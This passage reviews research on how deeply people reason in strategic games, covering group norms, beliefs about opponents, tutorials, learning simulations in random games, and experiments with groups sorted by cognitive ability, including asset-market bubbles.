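Both players reason three steps deep in the third round, but Bob has already taken five, so three is not his limit. An observer who saw only that round could miss this. If Ann had met someone who started at depth 9, the same adjustments would have brought them both to depth 5. The depth measured in a group that has played for a while may therefore be a poor guide to how deeply its members can reason.

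Matching the other player is not a best response, a difficulty the example leaves out. If Ann and Bob are both on 10 and both hop to 16, neither scores. Ann would have scored with 17. If she starts one number ahead and they make equal hops, she scores every round and Bob never does, so he would gain by making a longer hop. The same is true of the beauty contest. If everyone takes three steps from 50, they all guess about 15, the target is about 10, and a player who took a fourth step would win.

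A norm of equal depth is therefore very different from a rule such as driving on the left, which enforces itself because a driver who breaks it alone is likely to crash. A player who alone goes one step beyond the group's usual depth often wins. Something must discourage players from doing this, because hops would otherwise lengthen quickly, and Frey and Goldstone find that their growth is restrained.

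A norm could provide the restraint, but so could uncertainty about what others will do. Suppose Ann thinks Bob is equally likely to choose any number from 14 to 18. Every number from 15 to 19 then gives her a one-in-five chance of scoring, and any other number gives her none. She does just as well with 16, the middle of Bob's range, as with 17, so she has no reason to lengthen her hop.

A norm that brought everyone to the same depth of reasoning could also make some groups less stable. In a cobweb market with a steep negative slope, forecasters who reason to different depths partly cancel out each other's errors, and such a norm would remove that benefit.

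### Learning from the same results

Members of a group see the same numbers and scores every round, so they could come to behave alike by each learning separately from that shared history. In a hypothetical example, one group of three players starts with hops of 1, 2 and 3, and another with hops of 5, 6 and 7. After each round, every player moves their hop halfway to their group's average, because hops near the average have been scoring best.

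| Round | Group A's hops | Group B's hops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 5, 6, 7 |
| 2 | 1.5, 2, 2.5 | 5.5, 6, 6.5 |
| 3 | 1.75, 2, 2.25 | 5.75, 6, 6.25 |

These invented players would pass all of Frey and Goldstone's tests, even though none of them has any idea how deeply people in the group ought to reason. The groups would differ, one member's hop would predict the others', variation would shrink, and shuffling the players would destroy the pattern. Reshuffling rules out the possibility that players were all drifting the same way regardless of their group, but it cannot distinguish a norm from shared feedback because it breaks up both.

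Real players adjusted in roughly this way. In the Runway Game, players tended to shorten their next hop if they were ahead of the middle of the group and lengthen it if they were behind. Nagel found similar corrections in the beauty contest. Frey and Goldstone suggest that when everyone makes such corrections, the group converges on a common depth. This is a plausible explanation of the similarity, but it makes the norm a by-product of learning rather than a separate cause.

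Their own modelling also favours learning. In the model that fitted best in both the Mod Game and the Runway Game, each player keeps a score for every possible hop. A hop gains points if it would have put the player about one above other players' numbers, and older results gradually count for less. Players choose higher-scoring hops more often. The model does not include what members expect of each other or approve of. Its fit is not conclusive evidence against a norm, because the researchers did not check the model on new data. In the Mod Game, settings that fitted one part of the data predicted the rest very poorly.

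Whether the similarity counts as a norm also depends on the definition. According to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, a regularity in behaviour is a social norm only if people conform because they expect most others to conform and believe that others think they ought to. Frey and Goldstone interpret their results as norms in the number of steps that members expect each other to perform. This covers only the expectation about behaviour, which they inferred from players' choices. Their main analysis includes no measure of whether anyone thought a player should keep to the group's pace, or disapproved when someone did not.

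The norm may also apply to something simpler than depth of reasoning. Players did not take much longer to make longer hops, which fits Frey and Goldstone's suggestion that players use a shortcut, such as adding a fixed amount to an earlier number. If so, a group could customarily hop by six without any member taking three steps of reasoning.

### Changing what players believe about their opponents

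Experimenters can separate belief from ability by changing whom people think they are playing. In *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels*, Agranov, Potamites and colleagues (2012) had 329 students play the beauty contest with a multiplier of 2/3. Some faced seven fellow students. Others faced numbers already chosen by seven economics graduate students, who the instructions said were trained in such games, and others faced seven computers that picked numbers at random. The closest guess won $10.

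The table shows the average guess and how the researchers classified the students, using Nagel's method.

| Opponents | Average guess | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Equilibrium, or very near it | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellow students | 35.1 | 8% | 25% | 18% | 8% | 0% | 41% |
| Graduate students | 28.6 | 10% | 20% | 20% | 5% | 10% | 35% |
| Random computers | 34.3 | 9% | 49% | – | – | – | 42% |

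Students guessed lower against graduate students than against each other, so at least some of them had been holding back because of what they believed about their opponents. But students did not generally move up one level, and levels 2 and 3 together accounted for about a quarter of them in both cases. The clearest difference is that a tenth of those facing graduate students guessed below 1, while nobody did against fellow students. These people had probably seen where the reasoning leads, and acted on it only when they thought their opponents had seen it too.

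The computers provide a direct test of ability because players don't have to guess how their opponents think. The computers' average should be about 50, and since a player's own guess also counts toward the average, the best choice is 31.8. Anyone who can take one step of reasoning should choose a number near that and has no reason to go further, but only about half of the students did so. About half also showed at least one step of reasoning against each of the other two kinds of opponent. Beliefs about opponents therefore seem to change how many steps the strategic reasoners take, while roughly half of the students do not reason strategically in this game at all.

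The average guess was almost the same against computers as against fellow students, even though twice as many students were at level 1 against computers. Against fellow students, deeper reasoners lowered the average, but more people chose high numbers, which roughly offset their effect.

In a further test, 54 students each submitted eight guesses, one for every possible mix of computer and graduate-student opponents. The average guess fell as graduate students replaced computers. Just over half of the 54 students appeared to choose at random, and the others lowered their guesses as their opponents became more sophisticated. Because the same people made all eight guesses, differences in ability between groups cannot explain the fall.

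Strict level-k theory cannot easily explain these results, because it assumes that players always believe everyone else reasons less than they do. Agranov and colleagues modify it by assuming that students place the graduates exactly one level above themselves. A level-2 student, who would guess 22 against her peers, then expects the graduates to guess about 14 and chooses just under 10. Her guess looks like level 4, but she has only added one step to the guess she expects from the graduates.

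People's response to stronger opponents is also hard to predict. Agranov and colleagues describe an experiment by Georganas, Healy and Weber in which players faced either a random opponent or the person with the highest or lowest score on a quiz. Some players changed their choices against stronger opponents, but neither their own quiz scores nor their usual level predicted which players would do so.

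People's beliefs about their opponents cannot explain mistakes in games where the best choice does not depend on those beliefs. In a beauty contest with two players and a multiplier of 2/3, the lower number always wins. If the guesses are 30 and 60, for example, the target is 30. Zero is therefore the safest choice whatever the other player does. Yet in an experiment by Grosskopf and Nagel that Agranov and colleagues cite, most people began with numbers above zero because they had failed to understand the game.

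### Teaching people to reason further

Another way to test whether ability limits depth of reasoning is to remove that limit by teaching players the game. In *Reasoning about Others’ Reasoning*, Alaoui and Penta (2017) did this and then had the taught players face untaught opponents. If a player had stopped early only because of what she expected from such opponents, the lesson should not change her choice.

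The experiment built on one they had published in 2016. Two players each name a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that many tokens. A player who names exactly one less than the other earns 20 extra tokens, and if both name the same number, each earns 10 extra. With 20 as the anchor, a level-1 player names 19, a level-2 player 18, and so on. Each number from 12 to 19 corresponds to a single level, while 11 covers level 9 and everything deeper.

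The 2016 experiment divided students into a stronger and a weaker group, either by subject (mathematics and science against humanities) or by their scores on a short test. Players knew their own group and their opponent's. Both groups reasoned further against stronger opponents and when the bonus rose from 20 tokens (€1) to 80 (€4), although the larger bonus did not change the best response at each level. So the same person's depth of reasoning varied with the opponent and the stakes, which counts against a single fixed limit.

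Stronger students also considered how their opponents saw them. They chose lower numbers when playing a weaker student directly than when playing against a number that a weaker student had chosen against another weaker student. They apparently expected weaker students to think harder when facing a stronger opponent.

In the later study, 80 of the participants received a tutorial that explained how repeated best responses lead to 11. Lower choices mean more steps of reasoning. The table shows how far their average choice moved when they faced opponents who had not had the tutorial.

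| Player | Opponent | Change after the tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger group | Stronger group | −0.71 |
| Stronger group | Weaker group | No significant change |
| Weaker group | Weaker group | −0.85 |
| Weaker group | Stronger group | −1.92 |

Each number is one step of reasoning, so weaker students facing stronger ones went almost two steps further once they understood the game. Their ability had been limiting how far they reasoned. Stronger students facing weaker ones changed little, which suggests that they had already been reasoning as far as they thought worthwhile. Beliefs about opponents still mattered after the tutorial, as both groups still chose numbers about one step lower against stronger opponents.

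Practice could explain some of the change, since everyone took the tutorial after playing earlier rounds. Guesses in the beauty contest fall with repetition even when players see no results. Students may also have inferred from a lesson ending at 11 that the experimenters wanted that answer. But either effect should have lowered the stronger students' choices against weaker opponents too, so Alaoui and Penta's explanation fits the pattern better.

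Understanding the game did not lead everyone to play the equilibrium either. When both players had taken the tutorial and knew that the other had too, only about half chose 11, the equilibrium number.

### Opponents who are too clever to predict

In level-k models, players always have a prediction of what others will do. A real player might believe that her opponent has thought carefully and still have no idea what he will choose. In *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?*, Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2021) designed a two-game experiment to detect this.

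In the simpler game, one of Bob's choices is best for him whatever Ann does. If Ann believes he is rational, she knows what he will choose and can be sure of a payoff of 12. Bob has no such choice in the larger game. If Ann can follow his reasoning, she can rule out some of his choices and expect more than 12. If she can't, she has to allow for all of them, and the choice that would otherwise be safe might earn her nothing.

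Ann should therefore value the larger game more if she can predict Bob, whatever her attitude to risk. If she values the simpler game at least as much, she probably cannot predict him. The researchers had participants choose in both games and then state how much each was worth to them. They added control games to rule out other reasons for preferring the simpler one.

About half of the choices were consistent with difficulty in predicting the opponent, and the share was 64 per cent among participants who believed their opponent was rational. One participant wrote, "my head is hurting from this back-and-forth thinking ad infinitum."

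Changing the opponent made less difference than it did in the beauty contest. Participants faced both an undergraduate and a doctoral student in economics, and about 70 per cent could predict both or neither. About 12 per cent could predict only the undergraduate, and about 18 per cent only the doctoral student. A reputation for cleverness therefore does not always make someone harder to predict, perhaps because people expect an economist to follow the textbook.

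These results make it harder to separate ability from belief as explanations for shallow reasoning. A player may take few steps because she thinks others will go further than she can follow, rather than because she thinks they will stop. In repeated play, she can track the group's movement without understanding the reasons for it. Her hop would then resemble everyone else's even without a group norm.

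### Language models that stop early

Experiments with language models show that beliefs about opponents can keep reasoning shallow even where no group exists to form a norm. In *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025) had eight models play the beauty contest and two other games. When the instructions stated how deeply the opponent reasoned, most models could work out the best response even at considerable depths. When the models chose their own depth in the beauty contest, six of the eight most often stopped at level 3 or 4. The exceptions were OpenAI's o3-mini, at level 9, and Mistral Small, at level 1. These results depended on the prompt. In separate runs that specified no opponent, three models usually chose the equilibrium. Against a human opponent, all eight usually stopped between levels 2 and 4, and against a copy of themselves, all eight usually chose the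 equilibrium. The researchers think the models learned how people tend to play from their training data, so the results are evidence that depth can follow beliefs, but not independent evidence about how people come to hold those beliefs. Models newer than these 2025 ones may behave differently.

### How to tell a norm from learning

Moving a player trained in one group to another could test whether ability limits how far she hops. Suppose Ann spends 100 rounds in a group whose players hop three numbers at a time, then joins a group whose players hop nine. If her hop soon rises to nine, ability was not what kept it at three. But the rise would not show that the new group had a norm, because a player who only learned which hops scored points would change in the same way.

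Frey and Goldstone came close to running this experiment by accident. Their online version of the Runway Game let people return as often as they liked, so 51 accounts filled 134 places in 17 groups. The median hop was 9, against 3 in each of the two laboratory versions. At two numbers a step, a hop of 9 is 4.5 steps, well beyond the usual limit. Frey and Goldstone suggest that experienced players, though usually in the minority, led newcomers to make larger hops, perhaps because players pay most attention to the highest numbers.

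The evidence for this is weak. The number of sessions a player had attended before this experiment had no detectable effect on her hop, and the effects of later experience did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance. The people who kept returning may also have differed from ordinary students in other ways. Still, such long hops make it unlikely that three steps is a fixed limit on what people do in these games, even if many players were only adding nine.

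A better test would have some participants play with people and others with programs that repeated a real group's earlier choices. Everyone would know which they were facing. If players matched the programs' hop as quickly as they matched other people's, shared feedback would be enough to explain the similarity. If they matched only other people's, social expectations would be a more likely cause.

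The experimenters could also make conformity lose points by programming the other players to move exactly six numbers each round from the same starting point. A player who started level with them would score by moving seven and get nothing by moving six. Someone learning from payoffs should soon switch to seven, but someone following a norm might stay at six, at least if the others were people rather than programs, and might give up points to punish a member who broke away.

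Finally, researchers could ask players, before each block of rounds, how far they expect the others to move and how far they think the others believe a member should move. Paying for accurate answers would encourage players to take the questions seriously. If players' hops followed what they expected others to do but not what they thought others approved of, the group would have a shared habit rather than a norm in Bicchieri's sense.

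## Thousands of random games: does thinking a step ahead restore convergence?

Researchers often chose the games in the previous sections because they expected cycles or convergence. To learn what is typical, others have filled payoff tables with random numbers and simulated players learning the resulting games. In these simulations, players who think one step ahead converge in most games where each player has five possible moves. When each player has 20, they tend to fail to converge in the same games as players who learn only from past play.

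### Best replies that run in circles

Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2019), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, begin with simple players who take turns and always choose the best reply to the other's last move. In their example, two players, here called Ann and Bob, have four possible moves each.

| The other player's last move | Ann's best reply | Bob's best reply |
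|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |

If Ann has just chosen 1, Bob replies with 2, Ann replies with 2, Bob switches to 1, and Ann returns to 1. They repeat these moves forever, which is called a best-reply cycle. If both choose 3, neither wants to change, so this is a pure equilibrium (a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises).

Play can start from any of Ann's four moves or any of Bob's four. Five of these eight starts lead to the cycle and three to the equilibrium. Pangallo and colleagues use a simpler measure, which counts only the moves where play can end up. Each player has two moves on the cycle and one at the equilibrium, so the share on cycles is 2/3. This is slightly higher than the 5/8 of starts that lead to the cycle in this game, but it exactly matches the average share of such starts across all four-move games with one cycle of this length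 and one pure equilibrium.

Deeper reasoning does not by itself break the cycle. If both players have just chosen 1, Ann chooses 1 at level 1, 2 at levels 2 and 3, and 1 again at level 4. These four choices repeat at higher levels.

If the payoffs are independent random numbers, every arrangement of best replies is equally likely, so we can find how common cycles are by counting arrangements. A four-move game has eight best replies with four options for each, which makes 4⁸ = 65,536 arrangements. There are 72 ways to place a cycle like Ann and Bob's, 4 ways to add a pure equilibrium and 15 ways to fill in the remaining replies. Multiplying these gives 4,320 arrangements, or about 7 per cent of the total. The same kind of counting gives the shares below.

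| Moves per player | Games with no cycle | Games with no pure equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 67% | 26% |
| 10 | 39% | 33% |
| 20 | 23% | 35% |
| 50 | 10% | 36% |

Larger games have more cycles but the same average number of pure equilibria. With N moves each, the table has N² cells, and each cell has a 1 in N² chance of being a best reply for both players, so the average number of pure equilibria is always one. Cycles become more numerous because a larger table can contain longer cycles as well as short ones.

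### Learning that turns chaotic

Real players remember more than the last move. Random-game studies often use a simple form of experience-weighted attraction (EWA), the score-keeping model that Camerer and colleagues fitted to beauty contests. Each round, a player updates every move's score:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + what the move would earn now

The number α is the share of the old score that the player forgets. She then chooses each move with a probability proportional to e^(β × score), where β is the intensity of choice, as in the cobweb market with costly foresight. She responds to the opponent's current probabilities, as if she had watched a great many of their moves before adjusting.

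In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) gave this rule to pairs of players in random games where each player had 50 possible moves. Some pairs settled, some entered limit cycles and others behaved chaotically. In the most complicated cases, a move could have a probability as low as 10⁻⁷² for long periods and then briefly become one of the player's most likely choices. Payoffs alternated between calm periods and bursts of fluctuation, much as prices do in financial markets.

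Play tended to settle when players had short memories and one player's gain was close to the other's loss. It was least stable when they had long memories and their payoffs were unrelated. But when play settles because players forget quickly, it may settle far from any Nash equilibrium. No move's score can build up, so players may end up choosing almost at random.

Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games are impossible to learn by any method. A player could record a short cycle, predict the next move and do better, but predicting chaos that involves many moves at once would require an impractical amount of data. This argument applies to players who extrapolate from past play. A player who knows how the opponent learns could instead work out the opponent's next move, so it is worth testing whether such reasoning helps.

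### Six learning rules and one that looks ahead

Pangallo and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly drawn games with 20 moves per player and independent payoffs, running six learning rules from 100 starting points in each game. They chose most of the rules because experiments with people support them.

| Rule | What players respond to | How often play reached a mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
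| Reinforcement learning | Payoffs, compared with what they have come to expect | 21% |
| Fictitious play | The opponent's average past play | 32% |
| Replicator dynamics | Current payoffs, as in a population where successful types multiply | Never |
| EWA | Remembered payoffs | Under 15% |
| EWA with noise | The same, but seeing one move at a time | Under 15% |
| Level-2 EWA | The opponent's predicted next probabilities | Under 15% |

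A level-2 player assumes that her opponent uses plain EWA. She calculates his next update, then updates her own scores as if he had already made it. This requires her to know his learning rule, its settings and his payoffs, which in a 20-move game means 400 numbers. Like Selten's players, she overlooks that her opponent is also thinking ahead.

The EWA players forgot 18 per cent of each score per round, and β was about 4.5. If one move kept earning 0.1 more than another, players would eventually be about 12 times as likely to choose it. This was enough memory to avoid the almost random choices that short memories produce. However, players who forget at all usually cannot settle exactly at a mixed equilibrium. Every move in use there earns the same, so the moves' scores would become equal and players would choose them equally often, which the equilibrium rarely requires. Pangallo and colleagues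 therefore also counted play as converged if it settled near such an equilibrium.

The share of moves on cycles was a good predictor of how often play failed to converge. Pangallo and colleagues grouped games with the same numbers of cycles and pure equilibria and compared each group's share with its average failure rate. The squared correlation was about 0.84 for level-2 EWA and four of the other rules, and 0.78 for fictitious play. These figures describe groups of games, so a prediction for a single game can be wrong.

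Play can also fail to converge in games without best-reply cycles. In these games, it typically failed to converge about 35 per cent of the time when there was one pure equilibrium and about 20 per cent when there were two. Under replicator dynamics, the failure rate with one pure equilibrium was about 60 per cent, partly because the simulations had to stop when probabilities became too small for the computer to handle.

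These failures happen because learners drift towards any move that does better than average, even if it isn't the best one. In one three-move game, a player following replicator dynamics was earning 0.25. His best reply would have earned 1.60, but past play had reduced its probability to about 10⁻⁵³. Another move earned 0.29 and was already common, so it took over before the best reply could recover, and play stayed in a loop.

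### Where one step of foresight helps

Level-2 players did best in small games. In one three-move game with a cycle and no pure equilibrium, plain EWA became chaotic from every starting point, while level-2 EWA settled near the mixed equilibrium. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017) report that level-2 players converged in most cases when games had five moves. In individual runs, anticipating the opponent seemed to keep players out of cycles and bring them to mixed equilibria.

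Matching pennies shows how this can happen. Suppose the winner gains 1, the loser loses 1, and both players forget 18 per cent of their scores each round. Near the equilibrium, each round multiplies their distance from it by

√((1 − α)² + β²)

if they use plain EWA, and by

√((1 − α − β²)² + β²(1 − α)²)

if both are at level 2.

| Intensity of choice β | Plain EWA | Level-2 EWA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | × 0.91 | × 0.74 |
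| 0.8 | × 1.15 | × 0.68 |
| 1.5 | × 1.71 | × 1.89 |

When β is 0.8, one step of foresight turns growing swings into shrinking ones. When β is 1.5, players react so strongly that foresight makes them overshoot even more. Plain learners settle if β is below 0.57, and level-2 learners if it is below 1.11. A third level raises the limit only to 1.24 and a fourth lowers it to 1, so most of the benefit in this game comes from the first step of foresight.

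Pangallo and colleagues likewise found no substantial difference when they tried levels above 2 in random games. They give no separate figures for those levels, so this is weaker evidence than the level-2 results. It still suggests that the failures to converge in larger games don't occur simply because the players stopped reasoning one step too soon.

With 20 moves, looking ahead lost most of its advantage, and level-2 EWA was among the rules that reached mixed equilibria less than 15 per cent of the time. Its failures also matched those of plain EWA and replicator dynamics more closely than the other rules' failures did. Selten's theorem gives little reason to expect convergence here, because it requires slow adjustment and a condition that must hold in every direction in which play can drift, and a game with more moves has more such directions.

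### When the players' interests conflict

Conflict between players makes cycles much more common. Pangallo and colleagues measured conflict by the correlation between the two players' payoffs, which is −1 in a zero-sum game, 0 if the payoffs are unrelated and 1 if both players always earn the same. When each player has ten moves and the correlation is −0.7, only 2.7 per cent of games have no cycle, compared with 39 per cent when payoffs are unrelated.

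At that level of conflict, play failed to converge in about 70 per cent of runs with four moves and nearly all runs with eight. Above ten moves, the share of moves on cycles predicted the failure rate almost perfectly for five of the six rules, including level-2 EWA. When the correlation was clearly positive, play almost always converged, however many moves the game had. Foresight therefore helped least in large, competitive games, where simple learners had the most trouble converging.

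Fictitious play was the exception, and often converged even in large competitive games. Its players look only at past play, but they remember all of it. However, the comparison favours fictitious play, because the researchers checked whether each player's average past play had settled, not whether the players had stopped changing their moves. Two people who cycled through the same moves forever could pass this test, since each new round changes a long average less than the one before.

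### More than two players

*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Galla and Farmer, 2016) extends the EWA model beyond two players. As the number of players grows, the range of settings in which these simple learners settle at a unique stable point appears to shrink to nothing. In two-player zero-sum games, chaos appears only as memory becomes perfect, but with three or more players it also occurs when players forget at a moderate rate.

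Storing the payoffs limits the size of the games that can be simulated. A game with ten players and ten moves each has a hundred billion payoffs. The researchers therefore simulated smaller games and, for larger ones, used an approximate calculation that assumes each player has a huge number of moves.

Wiese and Heinrich (2021), in *The Frequency of Convergent Games under Best-Response Dynamics*, reach a similar conclusion for players who take turns making best replies. For any given number of pure equilibria, the share of games in which these players always converge falls to zero as the number of players or moves increases.

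But players may still be able to reach an equilibrium even if they don't converge to one from every start. In *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2023) prove that in almost every random game with many players and at least one pure equilibrium, a path of best replies leads to every pure equilibrium from any outcome that isn't one. In these games, if a randomly chosen player switches to a best reply at each step, play will eventually reach a pure equilibrium and stay there. This may take a very long time, but it doesn't require players to reason about each other.

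The order of moves matters for the same reason. Heinrich, Jang and Mungo (2023) show in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* that, across all games, it strongly affects whether players who make best replies converge. Ann and Bob take strict turns, but other orders are possible.

### Which cycles last

A cycle of best replies may not last if players learn gradually. In Ann and Bob's game, Bob's best reply to Ann's 2 is 1, which earns him 16, but 3 would earn him almost as much, 15. If he drifts to 3, Ann's best reply is also 3, so they leave the cycle and reach the equilibrium.

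*Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) gives an exact test of whether a cycle is stable, meaning that players who start from slightly different positions still follow it. The test covers replicator dynamics and a continuous version of fictitious play, and any cycle that is stable under either is stable under both. The test runs quickly on any proposed cycle, though finding the stable cycles in a large game may be much harder.

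They also prove that some cycles are stable whatever the exact payoffs. If an arrow runs from one outcome to another whenever a single player can gain by making that move, then a closed loop of arrows is stable when no arrow leads out of it. Two famous examples are a game with three choices per player that Lloyd Shapley described in 1964 and a three-player game that James Jordan published in 1993. In both, learners end up circling through six outcomes. In some versions of Jordan's game, players earn far more on the cycle than at the equilibrium.

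Loops of four outcomes, like Ann and Bob's, are a special case because if fictitious play follows a stable one, the players' average choices approach a Nash equilibrium even though their actual choices keep circling. This helps explain why Pangallo and colleagues found that fictitious play usually converged when cycles involved two moves per player, but not three. Neither rule in the new test has players think ahead, so the test cannot show which cycles would persist if they did.

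### Are random games anything like real ones?

The main objection to this research is that nobody plays random games. In a beauty contest, guesses of 21 and 22 do almost equally well, whereas in a random table the payoffs of neighbouring moves are unrelated. A beauty contest with whole numbers from 0 to 100 has 101 moves, so we would expect cycles from its size alone, yet repeated best replies lead down towards zero. The Mod Game has only 24 moves, but with two players all of them lie on cycles. A game's structure can therefore matter far more than its size.

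Pangallo and colleagues reply that random games are a baseline, and compare their approach with the ecologist Robert May's work in the 1970s, which found that large random ecosystems tend to be unstable. Many real ecosystems have lasted a long time, so ecologists began to look for the features that keep them stable. Markets and other social systems often fluctuate, so researchers have less reason to assume they are stable. Most classes of games in which economists have proved convergence have no best-reply cycles, and games without these cycles are rare among large competitive games.

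To test how fragile those classes are, the researchers mixed random payoffs into potential games, in which a single function tracks every player's gain from changing moves. These games have no cycles and can serve as simple models of traffic. When the mixture was 80 per cent of the way to a potential game, the average share of moves on cycles was 5 per cent with three moves per player, but 35 per cent with 50. A large game that only roughly fits one of these classes may therefore still have cycles. However, the added payoffs were random, and real games may depart from a model in systematic ways.

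The results count against both views in the dispute. Level-2 players settled more often than plain learners in small games, which is hard to explain if deeper reasoning usually drives cycles. In large games, they settled far less often than they should have if deeper reasoning usually calms groups. But these are simulations, and the experiments that support the learning rules mostly used games with few moves. People facing 20 unfamiliar options might ignore most of them, which would make the game smaller.

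The researchers also tried only one way of thinking ahead. Both players were always at the same level, each believed the other was exactly one level lower, and neither changed level after a mistake. Mixing players of different levels can stabilise a cobweb market, and it might also help play settle in random games.

Another model shows how much such details can matter. *Deep and shallow thinking in the long run* (Nax and Newton, 2022) studies players who don't always update at the same time. Suppose Ann and Bob want to match, but Ann is on A and Bob is on B. At level 1, they match as soon as one switches and the other doesn't. At level 2, Ann expects Bob to switch to A, so she stays on A. Bob expects Ann to switch to B, so he stays on B, and the extra step of reasoning leaves them settled on a mismatch.

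Occasional mistakes eventually free them. Nax and Newton prove that if A is the better bet for someone unsure what the other player will do, players at any level will both play A most of the time in the long run, as long as mistakes are rare.

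## Groups sorted by cognitive ability

The simulated players in random games differed only in how they learned and how far ahead they looked. People with high cognitive ability may differ from others in many more ways, so a group of them won't necessarily behave like a group that takes extra steps of reasoning. Some experimenters have tested people's cognitive ability and then grouped the high scorers together. These groups converged faster in a beauty contest, kept prices close to an asset's known value and cooperated more. But all of these games have outcomes where a group can settle, and none has choices arranged in a ring.

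### Ability is not depth

Cognitive ability here means skill at solving reasoning problems, as measured by a test. A player with high ability may take few steps of reasoning in a game because she expects the others to take none. She may also do well for reasons unrelated to depth of reasoning, such as remembering past rounds or sticking to a plan.

*Cognitive Skills, Strategic Sophistication, and Life Outcomes* (Fe, Gill and Prowse, 2020) studied more than 700 children and found that cognitive ability and theory of mind both predicted level-k behaviour. *Strategic Intelligence* (Bernard and Nagel, 2021) measured analytic skill separately from skill at anticipating competitors, and found that a combination of the two predicted profits in experimental markets. This suggests that they are different skills, although two imperfect measures of one skill could also predict profits better together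 than either does alone.

### Faster convergence in the beauty contest

Gill and Prowse (2016), in *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium*, ran a repeated beauty contest with groups sorted by ability. They gave 780 students at the University of Arizona a Raven's test, in which each question shows a visual pattern with a piece missing. They split each session at the median score, then formed 75 groups of three high scorers, 75 groups of three low scorers and 110 mixed groups of three. Each group played ten rounds with a multiplier of 0.7 and a prize of $6 a round. Everyone knew whether each member of their group was a high or low scorer.

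In the first round, high scorers guessed 42.9 on average and low scorers 43.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By the tenth round, the average guess was 4.3 in groups of high scorers and 8.2 in groups of low scorers. The table shows how often groups were at or near the equilibrium of zero in the last two rounds.

| Group | All three chose zero | Average of 1 or less | Average of 2 or less |
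|---|---|---|---|
| Three high scorers | 29% | 45% | 54% |
| Mixed | 15% | 28% | 37% |
| Three low scorers | 13% | 25% | 31% |

Groups with higher cognitive ability therefore played closer to equilibrium, in a game where each extra step of reasoning leads there. If both kinds of group started with an average guess of about 43, the average fell by roughly 23 per cent a round among high scorers and 17 per cent among low scorers. Even the high scorers were slower than a group taking just one step of reasoning a round, whose average would have fallen by 30 per cent. Stray guesses explain some of the delay. About 1.4 per cent of all guesses were 100, and a single guess of 100 adds 33 points to the average of a group of three.

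Gill and Prowse also estimated depth of reasoning, using the previous round's average as the anchor and allowing some players to move up a level over the ten rounds.

| Player | Average level in sorted groups | Average level in mixed groups |
|---|---|---|
| High scorer | 1.97 | 1.76 |
| Low scorer | 1.63 | 1.52 |

When both opponents were also high scorers, high scorers reasoned further, by about a fifth of a step. Low scorers did not respond significantly to their opponents' ability. The gap between groups of high scorers and groups of low scorers is only about a third of a step, and more than half of it could come from high scorers adjusting to able opponents.

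In mixed groups, high and low scorers guessed almost the same numbers on average, yet high scorers earned $3.56 more over the ten rounds, in which the average payout was $20 per person. The earnings gap grew in the second half. According to the model, about 60 per cent of high scorers in these groups moved up a level during the game, compared with 28 per cent of low scorers. Gill and Prowse suggest that low scorers may have become discouraged as they fell behind, but they have no direct evidence for this.

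Neither high nor low scorers reasoned deeply enough to maximise their earnings. In simulations based on the estimates, players who ended at level 3 or 4 earned the most, even against low scorers. High scorers in sorted groups missed out on about $4.60 each, and low scorers in mixed groups on $7.75.

Distance from equilibrium is a poor measure of skill. In a more recent study, *How cognitive skills affect strategic behavior*, Gill, Knepper and colleagues (2025) found that cognitive ability and good judgment both predicted higher levels in the beauty contest, but people with better judgment chose zero, the equilibrium, less often. Choosing zero too early can lose. If the multiplier is 0.7 and the other two players guess 5 and 10, a guess of zero makes the target 3.5 and loses to the 5, whereas a guess of 4 would win.

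### Asset markets with and without bubbles

Sorting made a much bigger difference in a market for an imaginary asset. *Cognitive bubbles* (Bosch-Rosa, Meissner and Bosch-Domènech, 2017) used a design in which prices had repeatedly risen far above the asset's value and then crashed in earlier experiments. A 2015 working paper by the same authors gives the details.

Seven people trade shares for 15 periods. At the end of each period, every share pays a dividend of 0, 4, 14 or 30 units of play money. Each amount is equally likely, so the average dividend is 12. After the last dividend, the shares are worthless. A share's fundamental value is therefore 12 times the number of dividends left, starting at 180 and falling by 12 each period. Traders have all the information they need to calculate this.

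The researchers first tested 352 people in Berlin. The tests were three short questions whose obvious answers are wrong, two guessing games, and a counting race against a computer, which a player can win by working backwards from the end. The researchers then ran six markets with people who scored in the bottom 30 per cent and nine with people who scored in the top 30 per cent.

The table shows how far prices were from fundamental value the first time each group played, as a percentage of the asset's average value of 96.

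| Measure | Low scorers | High scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap in either direction | 70% | 7.7% |
| Average gap, with overpricing and underpricing cancelling out | 10% | −0.4% |
| Overpricing only | 33% | 3.6% |

All of the low scorers' markets had the familiar bubble and crash, while none of the high scorers' markets did. This is hard to see in the second row because low scorers paid too little at first and too much later. The low scorers' figures don't quite agree, since the first two rows imply overpricing of at least 40 per cent, but this discrepancy is far smaller than the difference between the groups.

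Careful reasoning leads to the fundamental value here. In the last period a share will pay about 12, so a trader who isn't seeking risk should pay no more than that. Someone who expects others to see this should pay no more than 24 one period earlier, and so on back to the start. But one or two extra steps of level-k reasoning would not have removed the bubble, because each step brings the crash forward by only one period. If traders expect a crash in period 14, they should sell in period 13, and if they expect others to do that, they should sell in period 12.

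The high scorers probably worked out the asset's value directly. Before trading in each period, everyone forecast all the remaining prices. High scorers predicted the steady decline from the start, while low scorers kept predicting that the current price would last. Bosch-Rosa and colleagues conclude that the usual bubbles in this experiment come from confusion, and they doubt that such markets reveal much about bubbles elsewhere. On that reading, the experiment shows the effect of understanding an asset rather than of thinking harder about other traders.

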